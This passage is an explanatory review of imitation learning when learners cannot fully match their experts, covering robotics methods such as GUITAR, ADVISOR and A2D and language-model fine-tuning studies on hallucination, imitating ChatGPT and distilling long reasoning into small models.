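Suppose the self-driving car that can't read an officer's gestures currently always stops. Half the time the officer is waving it on, and it would gain 1 point by going. The other half, the officer is signaling it to stop, and it would lose 5 by going. A driver who could see the difference would gain 0.5 on average. The car's only alternative is to go every time, which would lose 2 on average, so it can gain nothing and its completeness error is 0.5. A robot hand with three fingers can't copy a five-fingered grip either, but its error is small if its own grip holds the cup nearly as well.

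The expert's true reward is unknown and the learner's policy changes during training, so the researchers define ε_Π as the largest error over all policies in Π and all rewards in R. They introduced this "reward-agnostic" version in an earlier workshop paper, *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024).

The condition allows a misspecified learner, but not one far weaker than the expert. A learner that could make the best possible improvement in every situation could keep improving until its policy was optimal. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that theorists usually pair completeness with the realizable setting. A small ε_Π therefore describes a learner that has to act differently from the expert but can perform nearly as well.

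### GUITAR

The researchers' practical algorithm is GUITAR, for "GUiding ImiTaters with Arbitrary Resets". It infers a reward and trains a policy in alternation:

1. Start with any policy in the class.
2. Adjust the reward so that it favours what the expert does more often than the learner. Make only a modest change each time, so that the reward doesn't swing from one extreme to another.
3. Place the learner in recorded situations from the last step of the task, and train it to choose the action that scores best under the current reward.
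4. Do the same for the step before, letting the learner finish the task with what it has just learned. Continue back to the first step.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy with the lowest validation error.

Steps 3 and 4 are an older method, Policy Search by Dynamic Programming. Working backwards from recorded situations means the learner doesn't have to find the reward by chance. In a corridor with 20 forks and a single prize, random turns find the prize about once in a million attempts. A learner that starts at the last fork on the expert's path and moves back one fork at a time only has to compare two options at each of the 20 forks.

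With unlimited demonstrations, the average of the policies from n rounds satisfies

J(π_E) − J(π̄) ≤ T·ε_Π + T²·η + T·√(ln|R|/n).

The term T·ε_Π comes from misspecification and does not shrink with practice. The term T²·η comes from imperfect training in steps 3 and 4, where η is the error allowed in training, and more practice reduces it. The last term comes from the changing reward and shrinks with more rounds. Suppose T = 100, ε_Π = 0.05, η = 0.001 and R contains 1,000 rewards. After 10,000 rounds the terms are 5, 10 and 2.6, so the learner is at most about 18 points behind an expert who could score up to 100.

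Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that the misspecification term grows linearly with T, not quadratically like compounding error. This holds only if ε_Π doesn't itself grow with T, and it can be as large as T. They count the condition as met if ε_Π stays below some constant, which is generous. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so no learner can fall more than T behind the expert, and the bound is informative only if ε_Π is below 1.

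The bound also compares the learner with the expert rather than with π*. The walker who can take a ledge or a safe road scores 30 points less than the expert even on its best route, so T·ε_Π must be at least 30. A bound that loose doesn't guarantee that the learner will find its best route.

### Where to practise

GUITAR values each step by how well the learner itself would do afterwards, which is what the walker needs. Whether the learner finds the road depends on where it practises. If it restarts only from the records of an expert who always takes the ledge, it never trains on the road. It correctly values the ledge at 35 points. But if lack of practice would make it lose its way on the road half the time, it values the road at 30 and takes the ledge.

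Restarting from the expert's situations can also waste practice on situations the learner will never reach. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there. Or it might reach the expert's running speed and then be unable to steer around obstacles.

The learner should ideally restart from situations that π* visits, but π* is what it is trying to find. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest adding situations from other recordings, such as a robot's undirected play or clumsy attempts by a robot of the same build as the learner. The clumsy robot doesn't have to be good at the task, because GUITAR still gets the reward from the expert and uses the clumsy robot's recordings only for places to start practising. The learner can reach those places too, since it shares that robot's limits. This partly solves the problem of choosing starting situations,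 which Ross and Bagnell left open.

How useful the extra recordings are depends on C_B, the largest ratio of how often π* visits a situation to how often the recorded agent does. If π* spends 10% of its time in a doorway and the clumsy robot spends 2% there, C_B is at least 5. According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, recent work shows that a misspecified learner that learns only from recordings cannot avoid depending on some coverage coefficient of this kind.

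From their bound for limited data, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for M extra recorded steps to help a learner that has N steps from the expert:

C_B · (1 + √(c/(N + M))) < 1 + √(c/N), where c = ln(|Π||R|/δ).

This condition is more demanding than the informal argument suggests. With 1,000 policies, 1,000 rewards, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 extra steps, C_B has to be below 1.56 with 50 steps from the expert, and below 1.004 with 100,000. The clumsy robot in the doorway fails both. With unlimited expert data, the right-hand side falls to 1, and the condition can't hold because C_B is never below 1. Recordings that fail it may still help, but the formal result mainly shows that extra data can make up for a shortage of demonstrations. It doesn't establish that a weaker agent's situations are better places to practise than an expert's when demonstrations are plentiful. Support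 for that has to come from the reasoning about reachable situations and from experiments.

### Mazes and altered bodies

The experiments compare GUITAR with four other methods. Two are behaviour cloning, one trained on the expert's data alone and the other on both the expert's data and the extra data. The other two, MM and FILTER, infer a reward as GUITAR does, but MM always begins at the task's normal start and FILTER restarts from the expert's situations. For practical reasons, GUITAR, MM and FILTER all use standard reinforcement learning algorithms instead of the backwards search.

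In the main test, a simulated four-legged "ant" must get through a small maze. The expert takes the upper corridor, but a barrier blocks it for the learner, which has to take the lower one. The two routes share only the start and the goal. The expert earns 1.0 for finishing, and the learner can earn at most 0.9. A second version leaves the maze unchanged but ends the learner's run after 50 steps, too soon to reach the second half. A third test changes the learner's body. The ant has leg segments 38% larger and joint ranges shifted by 10 degrees, and a simulated humanoid has a right thigh 50% larger, a bigger right foot, and different limits on its hips and left knee.

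| Test | Source of the extra situations | Training runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked maze | A policy trained in the learner's maze | 10 | GUITAR was the only one of the three reward-inferring methods to solve it |
| Maze with a time limit | The expert's runs, cut off at the limit | 5 | GUITAR learned faster than FILTER |
| Altered ant and humanoid | A policy trained in the altered body | 5 | GUITAR learned faster than MM, and cloning did poorly |
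| Large maze, no added limits | Short or long runs from the expert's data | 10 | Short runs worked as well as all the data, and long runs failed |
| Standard bodies, very few demonstrations | The expert's policy with some random actions | 5 | Gains where the added data improved cloning, but none on the humanoid |

FILTER doesn't appear in the results for altered bodies because it can't run there. It requires putting the learner into the expert's exact posture, which can't be done without deforming the learner's limbs.

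The blocked maze gives the clearest result, and it fits the informal argument, since practising in the upper corridor doesn't help an ant that has to use the lower one. The formal condition doesn't explain a difference this large. With the experiment's 100,000 steps from the expert and 100,000 from the other policy, the bound improves by less than half a percent.

The researchers also helped the reward learner. For all three methods in the blocked maze, they gave it only the ant's position along one axis, which shows progress towards the goal but not which corridor the ant is in. They explain that the expert and the learner may solve the maze differently, and that the aim is to finish it somehow. This is sensible and fair to all three methods, but it means a person had already decided that the corridor didn't matter. With the ant's full position, the reward might have favoured the upper corridor,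 which the learner can't enter, much as the judge in the video game favoured stars.

A more serious limitation is that, in the main experiments, the extra data came from the best feasible policy itself or from a policy trained to stand in for it. A developer who already had such a policy would not need to search for one. The comparison also leaves out a learner that only clones the extra data, so it doesn't show how much of the task can be learned from those data alone.

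The researchers also tested poorer data (last row of the table) by making the expert's policy act at random 25% of the time for the ant and 5% of the time for the humanoid and a one-legged hopper. But those learners had the same bodies as the expert. None of these tests combines a learner that can't match the expert with data from a clumsy agent that shares the learner's limits, which is the case that would matter most in a robotics laboratory. The large-maze test suggests that the data needn't cover everything π* does, since short runs concentrated nearer the goals were enough.

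Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out a gap in the theory. Policy completeness, measured by ε_Π, doesn't account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake, and on a cliff none can. DAgger's guarantee does include a measure of recovery, u, but it assumes that the expert does the recovering. The researchers leave open whether u is the right measure for a learner that can't do what the expert would do next. After the same stumble on a ledge, for example, the expert may regain its balance in one step while the learner falls.

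## Experts who know something the learner cannot see

The learner on the ledge falls because it lacks the expert's balance. Other learners can make every movement the expert makes and still do badly when they copy the expert, because the expert acts on information they don't have.

Suppose a learner faces two closed doors that look identical. Opening one gives a reward of 1, and opening the other gives −1. Looking through a window first reveals which is which but reduces the reward by 0.1. The expert already knows which door has the prize, so it opens the correct door at once and earns 1. In the expert's records, it opens each door half the time, so a learner that copies this average behaviour opens a door at random and earns 0 on average. A learner can earn 0.9 by looking first, which the expert never does.

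As with the police officer's gesture, more demonstrations would not help, and neither does DAgger, because an expert who already knows where the prize is will always name a door and never recommend looking. Copying the expert also ignores what the learner does know, which is how often the prize is behind each door. If it is behind the left door 80% of the time, always opening that door earns 0.6 on average, but opening it 80% of the time, as the expert does, earns 0.36.

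Scoring each step by how well the expert would do from there can hide the benefit of looking. If the window is in a hallway that leads to the doors, walking past it scores 1 when the expert takes over afterwards, while looking scores only 0.9. A learner trained on these scores walks past the window and then has to guess.

A learner that inferred the expert's goal could work out that gathering the information it lacks is worthwhile, but it would need to know how much the reward penalizes doing so, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about that. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses prior assumptions about the reward where such evidence is missing. Its example is a robot that would do well to turn borderline fruit around and inspect it before picking, although no expert demonstrates this.

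### Averaging over hidden facts

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that this averaging is general. If the policy class includes every policy that uses only the learner's observations, the best imitation is

π(o) = E[π_E(s) | the learner observes o].

The learner reproduces the expert's average behaviour across all the situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose there are two doors, and across these situations the expert goes left with probability p and the learner with probability q. The imitation loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p.

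The average can be a very poor plan even when no single action is dangerous. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and can see only a short distance. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The imitator steps left or right at random until it can see an end. If each end is 20 steps away and the agent sees one step ahead, then on average the imitator takes 361 steps to see an end and about 381 to reach the goal, while picking a direction and turning back if necessary takes 39.

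Their "poisoned doors" task adds a safe alternative. In a version with four doors, three are unlocked. One of these gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and these rewards are reshuffled among the three doors every time. The fourth door gives 1 but needs a code, which never changes. The expert opens the door that gives 2. A learner that copies the expert picks an unlocked door at random and averages −0.67, although it could get 1 by using the code. Training on rewards after imitation doesn't easily fix this, because the learner must first stop favoring the unlocked doors and then find the code by chance.

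### Following the expert only where the learner can

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, imitates the expert where the learner can predict what the expert will do, and relies on rewards elsewhere:

1. Train an auxiliary policy by imitation alone, using only what the learner can see.
2. In each situation, measure the KL divergence d from the expert's action probabilities to the auxiliary policy's.
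3. Compute a weight w = e^(−αd), where α controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. Train the main policy on w times the imitation loss plus 1 − w times the reward-based loss.

At the two doors, the auxiliary policy gives each door 50%, so d = ln 2. With α = 10, imitation gets a weight of 1/1,024, so the learner can discover that looking helps. Once the learner has looked, the auxiliary policy can predict the expert perfectly, so w = 1 and the learner can imitate the expert from there. The same change in weight could help with the poisoned doors if the expert supplies the right digits once the learner starts on the code, since those digits are the same every time.

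Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks. The table shows results for four of the tasks, as average reward for the first two and percentage of successful runs for the other two.

| Training | Poisoned doors | Crossing a grid with lava | Navigating to a point | Navigating to an object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
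| Other mixtures of the two | −0.17 | 0.94 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.96 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

ADVISOR's developers designed some of the tasks to show the problem, so the navigation results are better evidence. They claim that ADVISOR matches or beats the alternatives everywhere, but on object navigation the reward-only learner ended with a slightly higher success rate. ADVISOR did learn faster there. After a tenth of the training, it succeeded 22.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the reward-only learner.

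A weakness of the method is that it weights imitation by how predictable the expert is, regardless of how much harm a wrong prediction would do. If a hidden hazard is present one time in 100, the auxiliary policy predicts the expert's usual action with 99% confidence. In the 99 ordinary cases, imitation keeps a weight of about 0.9, which pulls the learner towards the usual action even though it may be disastrous in the remaining case.

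### Retraining the expert to suit the learner

Another remedy is to change the expert. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) studies two small grid worlds in which the reward is −2 for each move, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a hazard. In Frozen Lake, the expert knows where the ice is weak and crosses safely, while a learner that doesn't know should walk round the lake. Tiger Door is similar to the two-door case, with a button that reveals the hazard.

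In the lake problem, the expert averages 10.66 points, a learner that copies it averages −26.6, and the best feasible policy earns 4. In the tiger problem, the figures are 6, −54 and 2. The −54 is the average of 6 and −114, as if half the runs ended at the hazard. Warrington and colleagues show that imitation is guaranteed to be optimal if the learner can reproduce the expert's policy exactly in the situations it reaches. If even a small divergence remains, the learner's reward can be arbitrarily low.

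Their algorithm, A2D, trains the expert and the learner together:

1. Collect runs under a mixture of the two policies, with the expert's share falling to zero.
2. Adjust the expert towards actions that pay well when the learner carries on afterwards.
3. Train the learner to imitate the adjusted expert, and repeat.

In the two-door example, opening the left door is worth 0 on average over the situations the learner can't tell apart, while looking is worth 0.9. The expert therefore learns to look, although it doesn't need to, and the learner can copy that. If the trainer instead scored the expert on each situation separately, opening the correct door would be worth 1 and the expert would never look. Warrington and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled estimates they use in practice can bias the expert's training because the two policies receive different information, but they consider the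 bias small in most environments.

A2D found the best feasible policy in both grid worlds. Another test used a driving simulator where, in half the trials, a child runs out from behind a parked truck. The expert knows whether there is a child and slows only if there is. A learner that imitates it accelerates past the truck and brakes too late. A2D learned more slowly than plain imitation but got more reward and avoided collisions. A2D needs an expert that the trainer can retrain, so it can't use recordings of human drivers.

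Walsman et al. (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, consider experts whose extra information lets them earn more reward than any policy without it. They give criteria that such an expert must meet for a learner to find its own best policy from the expert's advice alone. The two-door expert can't meet any adequate criterion of this kind, because it never advises looking. For such cases they propose ELF Distillation ("Explorer Learning from Follower"), which also uses rewards from the environment. It outperformed several strong alternatives in simulated grid worlds and a first-person game.

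### When demonstrations alone are enough

ADVISOR, A2D and ELF all need rewards during training. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when a learner can match the expert without rewards. It uses a graph in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first directly influences the second.

In the main example, a drone films traffic from above. It records the cars' positions and speeds but can't see the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver uses. In the graph, the positions, speeds and tail light all have arrows to both the driver's acceleration and the reward. The acceleration also has an arrow to the reward.

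The test for whether imitation can succeed starts by deleting every arrow that leaves the driver's action in the graph. If the action and the reward are then statistically independent given some set of quantities the learner can see, the learner can match the expert's reward by copying how the action depends on those quantities. If no such set exists, no method can guarantee a match in every world that fits the graph. The highway example fails the test because the unseen tail light connects the action and the reward. It would pass if the light affected only the driver's action, because the driver's responses to the light would then amount to random variation, which the learner could reproduce by choosing at random.

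Zhang and colleagues give a version with yes-or-no variables in which the expert always earns 1 and cloning earns 0.5. They call the clone suboptimal, but here every policy based on the drone's view earns 0.5. Their condition determines whether the learner can match the expert. When the learner can't, as with the two doors, cloning may be its best option or much worse than that.

The condition also implies that extra inputs can hurt. In another simulated highway, the tail light no longer affects the reward directly, and the learner can also see whether a car on the left brakes. That car responds to the tail light and to something connected with the weather, which affects the reward. Among the moments when the car brakes, bad weather is more common if the tail light is off. Because the expert reacts to the light, its recorded actions at those moments correlate with the weather, but the learner's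 own actions do not. A learner that ignored the left-hand car scored 0.0018 on a measure of distance from the expert's reward distribution, while one that used all its inputs scored 0.2937.

Zhang and colleagues can sometimes use the frequencies in the data to find a matching policy when the causal graph alone doesn't guarantee one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the analysis to several actions in a row.

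### Memory, and mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Over many steps, a learner may discover what the expert knew from the start. If the prize stays behind the same door for 100 rounds, it can guess in the first round, see the result and choose correctly in the other 99. The learner averages 0.99 a round even if it never looks through the window.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, give conditions under which memory closes the gap in this way. The hidden fact must stay fixed for the episode, the learner's observations must eventually reveal it, and the learner must be able to recover from early mistakes. They measure performance by average reward over a very long episode, so any fixed number of early mistakes barely affects the result. That measure is reasonable for guessing at doors but not for driving past a parked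 truck, where a single mistake can do serious harm.

Giving the learner a memory can backfire if it trains only on the expert's records. *Shaking the foundations* attributes this to a delusion in which an agent ["mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task"]. In the records, an action is good evidence of the hidden fact because the expert knew the fact when it acted. The learner's first action is only a guess, but after training on the records, the learner treats that action as if the expert had chosen it.

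A worked example shows how strong this effect can be. One of five levers is correct. The expert pulls it 95% of the time, and a light that signals "right" or "wrong" misleads 20% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random, and the light signals "wrong". If the learner counts only the light, its estimate of the chance that this lever is correct falls from 20% to about 6%. If it also counts its own pull as an expert's choice, the estimate rises to 83%. The learner then most likely pulls the same lever again, and each repetition strengthens the false belief, whatever the light shows. With the other figures unchanged, the light would have to mislead less than about 1.2% of the time for repeated failures to weaken the belief on average.

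*Shaking the foundations* (2021) remedies the delusion by treating the learner's actions as interventions, so that the learner gets information about the task only from their effects. DAgger-style training achieves this. The delusion doesn't arise when no hidden fact influences both the actions and the observations, and many practical tasks may be largely free of it.

Swamy and colleagues ran the lever task with different error rates. Learners trained in the situations their own actions led to eventually matched the expert whenever the light carried any information. Learners trained only on the records succeeded at some error rates and failed at nearby ones. In one failing case, the learner repeated its first random choice for 2,000 steps and did no better than chance.

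They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. Giving the learner its last five steps as input made behaviour cloning worse but caused no sharp decline under DAgger. The car that brakes once by mistake and keeps braking may have the same problem, if its own braking counts as evidence of a danger that a human driver would have seen.

Memory works in the lever task because every pull produces feedback, whereas at the two doors the useful information comes only from looking.

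### When to distil and when to learn from reward

Engineers can train the robot's policy on rewards instead of distilling an expert trained in a simulator, and use the hidden information only to estimate how good the policy's actions are. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), robots that imitated a privileged expert learned faster at first, but their performance levelled off below that of robots trained on rewards this way. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) applies the same approach to robots that must act in order to see. In the two-door example, the estimate for opening the left door would be 1 or −1, depending on where the prize is. The policy can't tell these cases apart, so training averages the estimates to 0 and favours looking.

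The 2017 result suggests that distillation has a lower performance limit. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, find that this depends on how random the environment is. In their setting, each observation is unreliable with probability δ. If the environment changes predictably, the learner can work out the true state from successive observations, and the loss from distillation can stay roughly proportional to δ however long the task. If it changes randomly, old observations go out of date. In the worst case, the distance between the expert's behaviour and the closest copy then grows with δ times the number of steps, however much the learner remembers. A sensor that misreads 1% of the time would then cause at least one error in 63% of 100-step tasks.

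Their experiments used a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. Without added noise, distillation with DAgger did best on all three and trained faster than reinforcement learning. When they added noise to the motors of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning did better, generally by more as the noise increased. Giving the learner more past frames sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help distillation.

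A2D adjusts the expert throughout training, but Song and colleagues got some of the benefit just by training the expert with noisier motors than the learner would have. When the noise level in the learner's environment was 0.2, some experts trained with more noise produced better learners than the expert trained at 0.2. The improvement was large for the humanoid and small for the dog. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a smoother expert does similar things in similar states, so confusing two states harms the learner less. The benefit disappeared when the learner's environment had no randomness.

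Song and colleagues tested three locomotion tasks in simulation, and they deliberately limited their theory to tasks that don't require gathering information. The older warnings therefore still apply to the two doors. For a robot whose sensors reveal nearly everything within a few frames, their results favour trying distillation first, and switching to learning from rewards if the motors or surroundings are unpredictable.

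Other recent work combines the two. In *PriPG-RL*, Amiri, Amiri and colleagues (2026) use a planner with privileged information to guide a reinforcement learner during training, and they ran the resulting policy on a real four-legged robot among obstacles. Deciding how much guidance to give remains difficult. One approach trains several models to predict what comes next and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) shows that this can fail in driving when the models predict only future sensor readings. If a parked truck hides a car, the models may all predict the same empty road.

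## Language models trained on answers beyond their ability

Developers first *pre-train* a chat model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The model can then continue a text, but it may respond to a question with more questions, as Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Developers therefore *fine-tune* it on example answers, again by training it to predict each next token. This is behaviour cloning, and the expert is the person or stronger model that wrote the answers. The expert may know facts that the model being trained lacks, or reason in ways that it can't reproduce.

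### Facts the model does not have

Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, points out that a language model can fail in the same way as the learner that copied a better-informed expert at the two doors. The model asks questions as rarely as a well-informed writer would, then guesses at the information it lacks and sounds as confident as the writer. The same can happen with skills, as when a model that is worse than the writer at mental arithmetic uses a calculator as rarely as the writer did. Gao adds that the model gives no sign that it guessed.

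In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ChatGPT's lead developer John Schulman argued that training a model to copy answers will not stop it from making things up. In his example, reported by The Decoder, the training answers include the genre of Star Wars, which was in the model's pre-training data, so fine-tuning teaches it to state something it has already stored. But if the answers also include the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, which was not in that data, fine-tuning teaches the model to answer without stored information.

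According to Goldberg, the model may memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good, or it may generalise and learn to supply a plausible film title whenever someone asks for one. Developers can't easily leave out the harmful examples because they have no list of the facts the model has learned. A model trained on another model's answers may also learn to answer "I don't know" to questions about facts that it has learned but the other model hadn't.

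Schulman and Goldberg both favour reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and loses reward for wrong ones. Goldberg concedes that a model that never says "I don't know" can't earn a reward for saying it, so it may first have to imitate some examples that do. Readers of his essay raised evidence against the argument. In OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, models fine-tuned on demonstrations made things up less often than both the base models and models further trained on human feedback. Another reader replied that the comparison with the human-feedback models held only for the largest model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes the effect of human-feedback training as debated.

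### Testing the argument

Testing the claim about copied answers requires finding out which facts a model has already learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S short factual questions, such as where a town is. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, as happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of different kinds of fact and tested it on other questions.

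| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, fully trained | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Likeliest answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only random samples ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
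| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

"Stopped early" means that training ended when the model did best on a separate set of questions, usually after five to ten passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, which it learned much more slowly. "Fully trained" means 50 passes, after which the model reproduced every training answer. The unknown facts lowered accuracy between these two points. In mixed training sets, accuracy was about 0.8 percentage points lower for each additional tenth of the set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and about 0.7 points higher for each additional tenth that consisted of known facts it had learned. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of question that weren't in the training set.

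The best training set contained facts that the model got right only some of the time. This suggests that fine-tuning can make such facts easier to recall, and a developer who kept only the examples the model answered most reliably would miss this benefit.

Gekhman and colleagues also changed the answers to "I don't know" for the unknown facts that made up half of a training set. With early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of all the questions, so its correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 per hundred questions, while its wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

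Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a model answers questions beyond its ability. They proposed that training teaches the model one "blind guess", the response that does best on average over the unfamiliar training examples, and that the model gives this response whenever a new question is unfamiliar. The model resembles the learner at two identical doors, whose best imitation is the expert's average behaviour.

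They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the answers of the model trained on the first set moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and those of the model trained on the second moved towards half B and half C.

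On open trivia questions, a model trained to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples said it more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned to random questions, and its use of the phrase was unrelated to whether it knew the answer. So the phrase has to be paired with questions unfamiliar to the model being trained, which vary from model to model.

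Reinforcement learning lets the developer choose which blind guess a model makes, though it doesn't remove the guess. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining to answer also scored −3, the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, which averages −1.75 with four options and so is better than declining. When declining scored 0, the model declined. Under those rewards, answering scores better on average only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

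A learned reward model can also misjudge answers about facts unfamiliar to it. Kang and colleagues found that overrating these answers did more harm than underrating them.

### A habit of guessing, or forgetting

After full training on unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues' model lost more than 40% of the answers it had previously gotten right every time. They think it learned to give answers with no basis in its stored knowledge, but the loss looks more like damage to that knowledge. A model that had only learned to guess when uncertain should have kept those answers.

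Later work has moved towards this explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the whole effect as forgetting. It trains a model on a mixture of well-known and unknown facts, then measures how many other well-known facts the model still gets right. The facts are largely unrelated, so a drop in that number can't come from the model reasoning wrongly from the unknown facts it was trained on.

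The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the model has learned to guess, the trainer should change the answers it copies. If it is forgetting, the trainer can limit how much fine-tuning disturbs what it already knows, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes work that does this. The success of "I don't know" labels doesn't show which explanation is right, because the labels remove unsupported answers and new facts together. Both effects may well be real. Kang and colleagues' blind guess would then explain the model's responses to questions it could never answer, and forgetting would explain why it fails questions it could once answer.

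*Stick to What You Know* also cites evidence that the harm extends to individual claims in longer answers, and that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. Some of the facts Gekhman and colleagues classed as unknown may therefore already have been stored in the model.

### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small public models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The copies looked excellent at first, and crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

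On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, these broad copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write like ChatGPT; when asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, for example, ChatGPT and the copy both gave an overview followed by a tidy list, but the copy's list was wrong throughout. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss these errors. Adding more imitation data barely helped, while starting from a larger base model steadily improved performance.

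A narrower target worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual test, and a model trained on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. They therefore blamed the difference in what the models had learned from pre-training, which fine-tuning on a thousand times less data could hardly make up. Their models are old now, but the crowd workers' experience is still a good reason not to judge an imitation model by how its answers read.

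### Long reasoning and small students

Many later models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a smaller model can train on those chains. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared training on long, self-questioning solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview with training on short ones from Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests, and the number in each student's name is its size in billions of parameters.

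| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
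| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student model with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short reasoning, and every larger one did better with long reasoning. The difference was largest for the 32-billion-parameter student, which scored nearly 14 points higher with long reasoning. The results are therefore also evidence that a capable student should copy the more demanding expert.

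The result for teacher size is weaker than the abstract implies. The abstract says that models of up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from larger teachers, but only the three smallest students did worse with the larger teacher, and both 3-billion-parameter students scored slightly higher with it. Some of the differences are also tiny. One of the five tests has 30 questions, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by two-thirds of a point.

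Size, too, is only part of the explanation. A 1.5-billion-parameter student already specialised in mathematics lost much less from long reasoning than a general model of the same size, which led Li and colleagues to suggest that small students lack knowledge of the subject. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the same question for small models that already reason at length, which might fail because they don't notice and abandon unpromising attempts, or because they lack information that no further reasoning could supply. Its experiments concentrate on problems that a model solves in 25% to 75% of 16 attempts.

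Li and colleagues also found that the tokens that changed most in training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". A student could easily pick up the habit of writing "wait" without the ability to then find the mistake. Since uncorrected errors compound over a long solution, long reasoning helps only if the student can do the checking that accounts for the extra length.

Still, the small students could benefit from some of the harder material. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when a fifth of its training solutions were long and the rest short, better than with either kind alone. It scored 45.8 when a fifth of the solutions came from the large teacher. The experiments don't rule out small models learning long reasoning, since they covered only ordinary fine-tuning on a few thousand problems.

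### When a teacher is too good

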